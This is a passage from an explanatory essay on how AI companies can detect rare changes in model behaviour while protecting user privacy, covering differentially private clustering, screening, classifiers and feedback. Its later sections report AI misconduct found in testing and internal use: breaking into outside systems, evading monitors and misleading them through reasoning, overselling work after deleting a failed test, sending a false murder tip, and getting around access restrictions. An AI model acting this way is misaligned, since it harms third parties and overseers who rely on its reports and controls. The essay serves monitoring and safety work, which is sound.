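Even the strongest privacy setting has an ε of 5, and it lost more than 90 percent of the topics. With 300 clusters, the average cluster contains 0.33 percent of the conversations, so a topic that makes up 0.01 percent of them is unlikely to get its own cluster.

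Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by 11 percent, but topic coverage fell by 36 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that private clustering systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which.

A language model that compared pairs of summaries nevertheless chose Urania's in 62 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the settings and keyword list. When a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The pairwise result is weak evidence of coverage, because the model was given one conversation at a time and could not detect which topics were missing from the full set of clusters. An analyst could therefore receive a readable set of clusters after a model update without realizing that most topics were absent.

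The evidence that Urania leaks less in practice is also weak. In 200 trials, the researchers tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in a set of about 100. Their detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio, where random guessing would score 0.5. With so few trials, that difference could easily be due to chance. The case for Urania rests on its mathematical proof, which also covers attacks nobody has tried.

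### Why counting is cheap and clustering is not

A common way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, in which the likelihood of a value falls exponentially with its size. If each conversation can change the count by at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At an ε of 1, the noise in the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of 2.

This noise is small compared with sampling error. In the earlier example, where the count rose from 24 conversations to 47, sampling alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 8.4. The noise raises this to about 8.7, and z stays at about 2.7.

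Finding a cluster center is harder because one conversation can affect all 768 of its numbers. Suppose a company added normally distributed noise to the sum of the embeddings in a group, with an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million. For a group of 100 conversations, the error in the center would have a length of about 1.5, while each embedding has a length of 1. For 5,000 conversations, the error would be about 0.03. Practical algorithms reduce this error, but it is still largest for small groups.

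Liu and colleagues attribute much of their loss to private k-means. As ε fell, it produced fewer usable centers. Many centers were far from the actual conversations, and some had no conversations assigned to them. If noise makes an empty cluster pass the size minimum, Urania gives it random keywords, so an analyst might see a new topic that nobody had discussed.

### When a new category may appear

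The company can avoid private clustering by having a language model give each conversation a label or keyword, then counting those. But publishing a new label can itself reveal that someone had a conversation matching it, so a label has to be common enough before the company publishes it.

Suppose an analyst adds Laplace noise to the number of users with each label and publishes the label if the result reaches a threshold T. A label with only one user may appear with a probability of at most δ. For that to happen, the noise must be at least T − 1, which has a probability of ½ × e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives:

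T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, T is about 14. If each user can have up to ten labels, the analyst must divide both ε and δ by ten, and T rises to about 155.

Swanberg, Desfontaines and Haney (2023), in *DP-SIPS*, describe the general problem, partition selection, as publishing as many items as possible under differential privacy. Urania uses an earlier rule by Desfontaines and colleagues:

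T = (1/ε) × ln[(e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1)δ)], rounded up

This rule gives the same threshold of 14 for one label per user, but only 132 for ten.

A threshold of 14 is lower than Clio's example minimum of 50. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, each from a different user, 14 is 0.006 percent and 50 is 0.02 percent. The formal rule becomes stricter than Clio's if ε is below about 0.27 or if each user can have several labels.

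Labels chosen in advance need no threshold, because their presence on a list reveals nothing about users. The company can publish a noisy count for "refused a question about pet medicine" even if the true count is zero. If refusals then rise from 0 to 25, the z-score is about 4.6 with the noise included, which is significant even among 2,000 tests.

Results released under a formal guarantee can still reveal facts about a small group. If an update breaks a file format that only 30 archivists use, a count could expose what the group is doing, even though differential privacy hides whether any one archivist is in the data. A company that wants to protect small organizations may therefore also need a fixed minimum group size.

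### Topics from keywords

A newer system from Google researchers, described in *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), replaces private clustering with partition selection. A language model writes a summary and five keywords for each conversation. The system releases only keywords that are common enough, and a model uses them to propose topics. The system then assigns every conversation to a topic and repeats the process within each topic.

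When ε is small, fewer keywords pass and the topics become broader. If none pass, the model proposes topics from general knowledge. Urania tends to produce a partly random grouping instead.

On six public datasets, a judge was better at matching conversations to CALLIOPE's topic descriptions than to Urania's. The two systems grouped similar conversations about equally well. CALLIOPE costs more because a model has to reread each summary at every level. Processing a dataset of over a million short requests cost about $175 with CALLIOPE, compared with $40 with Urania.

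Broader topics are easier to interpret than random ones, but they still hide rare changes. Suppose CALLIOPE has a total ε of 1 and builds three levels of topics. It uses half of its ε for keywords and the rest for topic sizes. Dividing the keyword half among three levels and five keywords per conversation gives each keyword an ε of only 1/30. By the rule of Desfontaines and colleagues, a keyword would have to occur in about 370 conversations, or 0.15 percent of a sample of 250,000, to appear in the results.

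*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using a language model to suggest missing categories. The system first finds categories in the data that pass the threshold. The model then suggests others that are probably missing, based on general knowledge and a description of the dataset. The system releases an artificial table that preserves relationships between categories, such as which topics have the most refusals. On WildChat, these tables gave correct answers to factual questions 12.7 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier method did.

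A language model could easily suggest "medicine for pets" as a category without seeing any conversations about it, but it would be much less likely to suggest "mentions goblins". This approach therefore brings back some of the guesswork that clustering was meant to avoid.

### How sampling strengthens the guarantee

If the company analyzes a random sample, most conversations cannot affect the results at all. Suppose it includes each conversation with probability q and keeps secret which ones it chose. The guarantee for all the conversations then becomes:

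ε overall = ln[1 + q × (e^ε − 1)]

Sampling one conversation in 1,200, as in the earlier example, reduces an ε of 5 for the sample to about 0.12 overall. It reduces an ε of 17 only to about 10, so sampling cannot make a very weak guarantee strong.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating or editing images. It reports a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, a far stronger privacy guarantee than any setting in the original Urania tests. Sampling probably explains much of the difference, but the paper does not give the sampling rate.

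The study shows that a company can use such a system on real traffic and get recognizable clusters, such as restaurant menus and floor plans. But the system produced only about 830 clusters, with an average of up to 2,500 conversations each, and the researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Noise also prevented precise comparisons of how requests were worded across categories.

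The study is weaker evidence that Urania could detect a behavior shift, because it measured what users asked for, not which images the model produced. The researchers also could not check the labels against the conversations. They judged the output only indirectly, by counting how often users asked for changes or started again with nearly the same prompt.

### Protecting people instead of conversations

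Urania and CALLIOPE guarantee privacy for one conversation at a time. If ε is 1 per conversation, the guarantee for someone with 20 conversations in the data weakens to an ε of 20.

To protect each user rather than each conversation, the company has to limit how much any one user can affect the results. If it allows up to ten conversations per user, it needs ten times as much noise. The standard deviation of the noise in the difference between two counts then rises from 2 to 20, and the z-score for the rise from 24 to 47 falls from 2.7 to about 1.1.

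The company can instead keep one random conversation per user. This needs no extra noise, and it discards less information than it seems to, because conversations from the same person tend to be alike.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) scales down the weight of heavy users' conversations instead of discarding them. The system matches each conversation to a fixed list of concepts with a total weight of at most 1, adds up each user's weights, and shrinks them if they exceed a limit. With a limit of ten, if a user has 40 conversations of weight 1, each counts as a quarter. This bounds the noise, but it also makes any change that mainly affects heavy users look smaller.

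### How weekly comparisons use up the guarantee

Comparing two published counts causes no further privacy loss, since the counts are already private. The total loss depends on how often the company analyzes the same conversations or people.

With fixed categories, the company can count each week's conversations once and compare any two weeks later. If the guarantee covers only single conversations, ε stays the same however many weeks the company publishes. With joint clustering, if the company clusters March with April and then April with May, it uses April's conversations twice, so their ε doubles. Rerunning the clustering to check a finding also adds to the total ε.

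A user-level guarantee weakens over time, even with fixed categories, because the same people come back. At an ε of 1 per week, the total for someone who uses the assistant every week for a year is 52. To keep that total at 1, the company has to use a weekly ε of 1/52. Even if each user affects only one count per week, the difference between two weekly counts then has a standard deviation of about 104, and a new category needs about 890 users to appear.

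Chen and colleagues track ε with a more precise method suited to normally distributed noise, under which the noise grows only with the square root of the number of releases. The standard deviation would fall from 104 to about 55, but a rise from 24 to 47 would still be impossible to detect.

A company could promise protection for each user's activity within a single week instead. That keeps the noise low, but it is a much weaker promise to someone who discusses the same illness for months. The company could also reserve most of its ε for the weeks around model updates, but it would then have less for placebo comparisons and for detecting faults that begin at other times.

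### Keeping conversations from the company itself

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from published results, but a company running Urania can still read the conversations. Google's confidential federated analytics removes that access. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) introduced the technique, which Google first used in its phone keyboard. Google later added a language model to analyze text as well.

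*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. A phone encrypts its data and specifies which programs may process it. Those programs run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to the approved programs. A language model labels each item, and only totals with random noise added leave the hardware. The code is public, so outsiders can check what the programs do.

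Google uses the system in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a model that sorts transcripts into topics and could also rate the accuracy of the app's summaries. Comparing these ratings before and after an update could reveal a behavior shift.

Lagzdin and Ramage report a user-level ε of 1 for the Recorder results. Cheu and colleagues say that the system protects a single upload from a device, so the two guarantees match only if each user uploads once. Google plans to let the system group uploads by user and week.

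According to Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, in June 2026 the system ran only on ordinary processors, used a model with just four billion parameters, and handled at most about 100,000 inputs at a time. A behavior that occurs in 0.01 percent of 100,000 inputs appears about ten times, which is below the threshold of 14 for a new category. Private clustering inside the protected hardware was still only planned.

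The hardware is not perfectly secure either. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) notes that researchers regularly find new ways to extract information from such systems. Google has therefore added a form of encryption that lets a server add up users' numbers without decrypting any individual's. Because this method only adds numbers, the phone has to do the labeling.

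Strict limits on access also make it harder to investigate an update. In an example policy from Cheu and colleagues, the system may use each upload only once, and decryption keys expire. An analyst who waits until after the update can label conversations from both periods with the same model, as long as the older keys are still valid. But the analyst cannot then reuse those conversations to answer a follow-up question.

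## How can rare changes be caught?

Minimum cluster sizes and added noise hide rare changes from anyone who sees only the protected results. A company can still look for these changes by exempting a few staff from the minimums, searching a much larger sample for one behavior, or studying conversations that staff are allowed to read. These methods weaken privacy, cost money or reduce coverage, and most work only for some kinds of change.

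### Removing the minimums for a few staff

Anthropic does not apply the aggregation threshold or the privacy auditor's check of cluster descriptions in its safety investigations. The few employees who can trace a suspicious cluster to accounts may also read flagged conversations in a secure environment, according to Tamkin and colleagues.

The argument for this exception is that the usual protections would also hide people who misuse the model. In one case, Clio revealed heavy traffic from several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster would probably have hidden them. In another case, many automated accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. That cluster was large and might have met the minimum, but no single conversation broke the rules, so staff had to examine the accounts to discover that they were working together.

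The objection is that protection then depends on access control. A leaked description of a 500-person cluster usually exposes nobody, but if a three-person cluster leaks along with the accounts behind it, all three people are exposed. One dishonest employee or stolen password could cause such a leak. Anthropic also limits how much data Clio collects and how long it is kept, but outsiders can't check whether staff follow these rules.

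A company could extend the exception to ordinary faults, such as needless refusals about dog medicine. The exception would then apply to anyone whose request the model handled badly, not just to people suspected of misuse. An analyst looking for such a fault needs to see small clusters but doesn't need to know whose conversations they contain. The company could lower the minimum for a few analysts while keeping the auditor and the ban on tracing accounts. This would not reveal small groups that k-means leaves inside larger clusters.

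### Screening a larger sample before clustering

The company can keep its minimums if it collects enough examples of the behavior first. Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.01 percent of conversations, and a screener checks five million of them. The screener finds 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other conversations:

| | In the sample | Flagged by the screener |
|---|---|---|
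| Conversations with the behavior | 500 | 450 |
| Other conversations | 4,999,500 | About 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | About 5,450 |

The 450 real cases make up only 8 percent of the flagged conversations, but that is over 800 times their share of the original sample. If they resemble one another, they should form one or more clusters that meet a minimum cluster size of 50. With a minimum of 500, even a cluster containing all 450 would be dropped, and the company would need to screen about six million conversations to reach the minimum.

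Clustering also helps separate real cases from false alarms. Suppose an update doubles the behavior's rate to 0.02 percent. The number of flagged conversations rises from about 5,450 to 5,900, which gives a z of 4.2. If clustering separates the real cases perfectly, the analyst can compare 450 real cases with 900, and z rises to about 12. In practice, some false alarms will end up in the same clusters as real cases, so the gain will be smaller.

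Screening saves little money if a language model still has to read every conversation. At Clio's 2024 prices, reading five million conversations would cost up to $2,250, while clustering the 5,450 left after screening would cost about $3. A simple program can reduce the reading cost by removing most of the irrelevant conversations before the model reads them.

Anthropic used a two-stage search in 2026 to find cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search covered roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal sources, none of them ordinary user chats. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

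Those four incidents involved only seven test runs. Clustering with a minimum cluster size of 50 could not have shown them, and a random sample of a million transcripts would have had about a 1 percent chance of including any of them. For events this rare and serious, the company has to search everything it can and examine each case individually.

Even a large search can miss cases. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it left out a set that should have been included, among them the transcripts of the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the missing set only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A better screener would not have caught these transcripts, because they were never screened.

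Screeners can also miss an incident because the model's own reasoning misleads them. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read models' reasoning, missed the incident that concerned the company most, involving Claude Mythos 5. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitors treated that description as true. A screener that checked only the model's actions would be less likely to make this error, but it would have less information about the model's intentions.

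### What to ask the screener

The main limit of screening is that someone has to choose what to screen for. A screener for dangerously wrong medical advice will not flag a new habit of refusing to discuss animals. But screening for something very broad achieves little. For example, the Stanford researchers' definition of friction covered about half of all conversations, so keeping only those would at best double the share of any particular problem.

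One solution is to examine conversations about a particular situation instead of searching for a particular fault. Anthropic did this for the computer-use launch and the US elections in 2024, when staff knew where new problems were likely but not what they would be. Some of the election clusters led to further Clio runs and limited manual review. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, rather than an unforeseen kind of harm.

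Screening for specific kinds of conversations works well when an update adds an ability, since the company knows which conversations use it. It works less well for side effects. If a company trains a model to be more careful about human medicine, an analyst might think to screen for all questions about medicine, including those about animals. But the analyst would have no reason to screen for questions about old file formats, even if the update changed those answers too.

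### Classifiers for rare categories

If the company already knows which rare behavior matters, it can count it directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three categories, along with changes in the model's replies after an update to GPT-5:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies in production |
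|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

(For suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The 65 percent in the first row is for difficult mental health conversations.)

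These categories are rare, but 0.01 percent of 2.5 billion daily messages is still 250,000 messages a day. A random sample of 250,000 messages would contain only about 25 that show signs of psychosis or mania. If OpenAI sampled 250,000 weekly users instead, about 175 of them would show such signs. But it would have to run the classifier on all of each user's messages from that week and, at least briefly, link the results to accounts, which would give it a list of people who may be having a psychiatric emergency.

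Collecting enough messages is not the main difficulty for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI does not report how often the earlier model gave undesired replies in production, but suppose the rate fell by 65 percent, from 20 to 7 percent. About 105 relevant messages from each version would usually be enough to detect this. With relevant messages at 0.01 percent of traffic, finding that many means checking about a million messages per version, a tiny part of one day's total.

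Accurate labels are harder to obtain. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable because its tools keep changing. A future rise from 0.01 to 0.02 percent therefore wouldn't prove to an outsider that more users are in crisis.

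Deciding what counts as a bad reply can also be difficult. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another in only 71 to 77 percent of cases. A classifier can apply one definition consistently, which is enough to compare two model versions, but some clinicians will disagree with that definition.

OpenAI also tested both versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each category. These tests give far more relevant examples than a random sample, but they exaggerate some changes:

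| Category | Desired replies before, hard tests | Desired replies after, hard tests | Implied fall in undesired replies | Fall in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

The tests correctly showed an improvement in all three categories, but in two of them undesired replies fell much less in production than in the tests. The production figures don't isolate the new model's effect, because OpenAI also introduced other safeguards, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models. The reported fall for suicide and self-harm includes the effect of those safeguards.

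Some behaviors are too rare even for this kind of comparison. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002 percent of completions. At that rate, 25 million completions would contain at most about 50 cases. Classifiers can still help if they trigger a response to each case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

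### Feedback as a screener

User feedback helps screen conversations without anyone at the company having to decide what to look for. A user who presses thumbs down flags the conversation based on their own idea of a bad answer.

Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are about medicine for dogs. Users normally press thumbs down in 0.2 percent of conversations. After an update, the model refuses every question about dog medicine, and 2 percent of those owners press thumbs down:

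| One week | All conversations with a thumbs-down | Those about dog medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 140,000 | 14 |
| After the update | About 140,000 | 140 |

This screener misses 98 percent of the refusals, but the change is still obvious (z ≈ 10). If an analyst clusters only the conversations with a thumbs-down, the 140 about dog medicine can meet a minimum cluster size of 50. A random sample of 140,000 conversations would contain only roughly 14 on dog medicine, too few to form a cluster. Feedback also costs almost nothing to collect.

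This result depends on users pressing thumbs down more often for a fault (2 percent) than for an ordinary answer (0.2 percent). If they don't, feedback doesn't make the fault easier to find. If they like the fault, as many did with GPT-4o's flattery, feedback makes it harder to find. People also can't report what they don't notice, such as a subtle error in code they never read. And because analysts don't know what share of affected users respond, they can't work out from 140 complaints that the model refused 7,000 questions.

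### Conversations that people may read

Some users let a company use their conversations, and others publish their own. Researchers can't always read the conversations a company has permission to use. METR received only clusters and counts, even though the users in its sample had opted in.

Researchers can read every conversation in a public dataset. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and the staff of Transluce, the research organization that published the study. The researchers first read individual sessions and chose two patterns to measure. In "overselling", the agent gives a false or overconfident account of its work. In "monitor evasion", it weakens tests or reviews without permission. The researchers then wrote detailed criteria with Claude's help and had a language model apply them to the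 sessions.

In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Clustering the requests would have shown only that someone wanted tests updated. Reading the transcript let the researchers compare what the agent did with what it reported.

Reading sessions works best for behaviors that are uncommon but not extremely rare. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9 percent of SWE-chat sessions, so someone who reads 156 random sessions has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. For a behavior that occurs in 0.01 percent of sessions, they would have to read about 30,000 to have the same chance.

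The two sources also gave very different results:

| Severe behavior | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

At the SWE-chat rate, Transluce's sessions would have contained about 70 severe cases of monitor evasion, but they contained at most one. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the way people gave instructions. Zhang warns against comparing models on this data, because each was used in a different, non-random set of sessions. A company that mainly monitors its own staff's sessions could therefore see almost no cases of a behavior that is fairly common elsewhere.

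### A company's own use and tests

Companies usually have much more freedom to examine their own use of a model than the public's, and they can do so before release. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several internal sources of evidence, including informal observation by staff, automatic monitoring of internal Claude Code use and monitoring of proposed code changes. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, staff saw the model aggressively acquire authentication tokens, the codes that give software access to a service, during internal pilot use.

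Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that the company found in October 2026 or earlier:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in a tool for fetching web pages

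*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a murder, with no name or contact details. It also reports that agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. It told the agencies involved and turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

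Close examination can catch cases like these that clustering might miss. The agents were supposed to find information online, so their tasks would have looked harmless in a cluster of requests. One police tip and 20 visa applications are also too few to meet most aggregation thresholds.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic found the cases in a review that began in July, and sees the delay as a sign that the company knew too little about what its models were doing at the time. Permission to read a transcript is of little use until a person or program examines it.

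Internal use also covers a narrow range of requests. Employees of an AI company write a lot of code and probably ask few questions about dog medicine. Even if their requests had the same mix of topics as the public's, only about ten in 100,000 internal conversations would be about dog medicine.

### From one incident to a comparison of models

A single incident can't show that an update made a behavior more common. If a model submitted no false tips before an update and one after it, chance could easily explain the difference. With equal numbers of tests before and after the update, the analyst would need about six cases after it and none before to make chance an unlikely explanation.

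The company can instead recreate the situation and run it many times with each model. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, in which the only solution to an exercise lay outside the systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. About a dozen runs per model are usually enough to detect a difference that large.

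This is strong evidence that the newer models behave differently in the simulation, but it doesn't show how often any of them would take harmful actions in real use. In the simulation, the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The method also needs an incident to start from. Anthropic admits that its tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and showed signs of both simulation and reality.

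### Matching the method to the change

What works best depends on how common the change is and whether anyone has thought to look for it:

| Kind of shift | Example | Best method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and common | More sycophancy | A fixed category, counted in a random sample | Labeling errors |
| Unknown and common | A new verbal habit | Word counts or clusters of answers | Many harmless differences to sort through |
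| Known and rare | Worse replies to people with signs of psychosis | A classifier on millions of messages, with clustering of what it flags | False alarms |
| Unknown and rare, but annoying | Refusals about dog medicine | Clusters of conversations with negative feedback | No reliable estimate of the rate |
| Unknown and rare, and hard for users to notice | An agent that submits forms it shouldn't | Close examination of internal use, tests and public transcripts | Few cases, and tasks unlike those of most users |
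| Rare misuse by a few accounts | Reselling access | Clustering without minimums | Protection depends on access control |

Once a company has one clear example of a change it didn't know to look for, it can search for more. If a dog owner complains about a refusal, an analyst can write a screener for questions about animal medicine and run it on five million stored conversations from before the update and five million from after. If one conversation in 10,000 is about animal medicine, each set should contain about 500. If the old model refused almost none of them and the new one refuses nearly all, the analyst has confirmed the change, even though only one user complained. A company that deletes conversations quickly to protect its users has less time to run this search.
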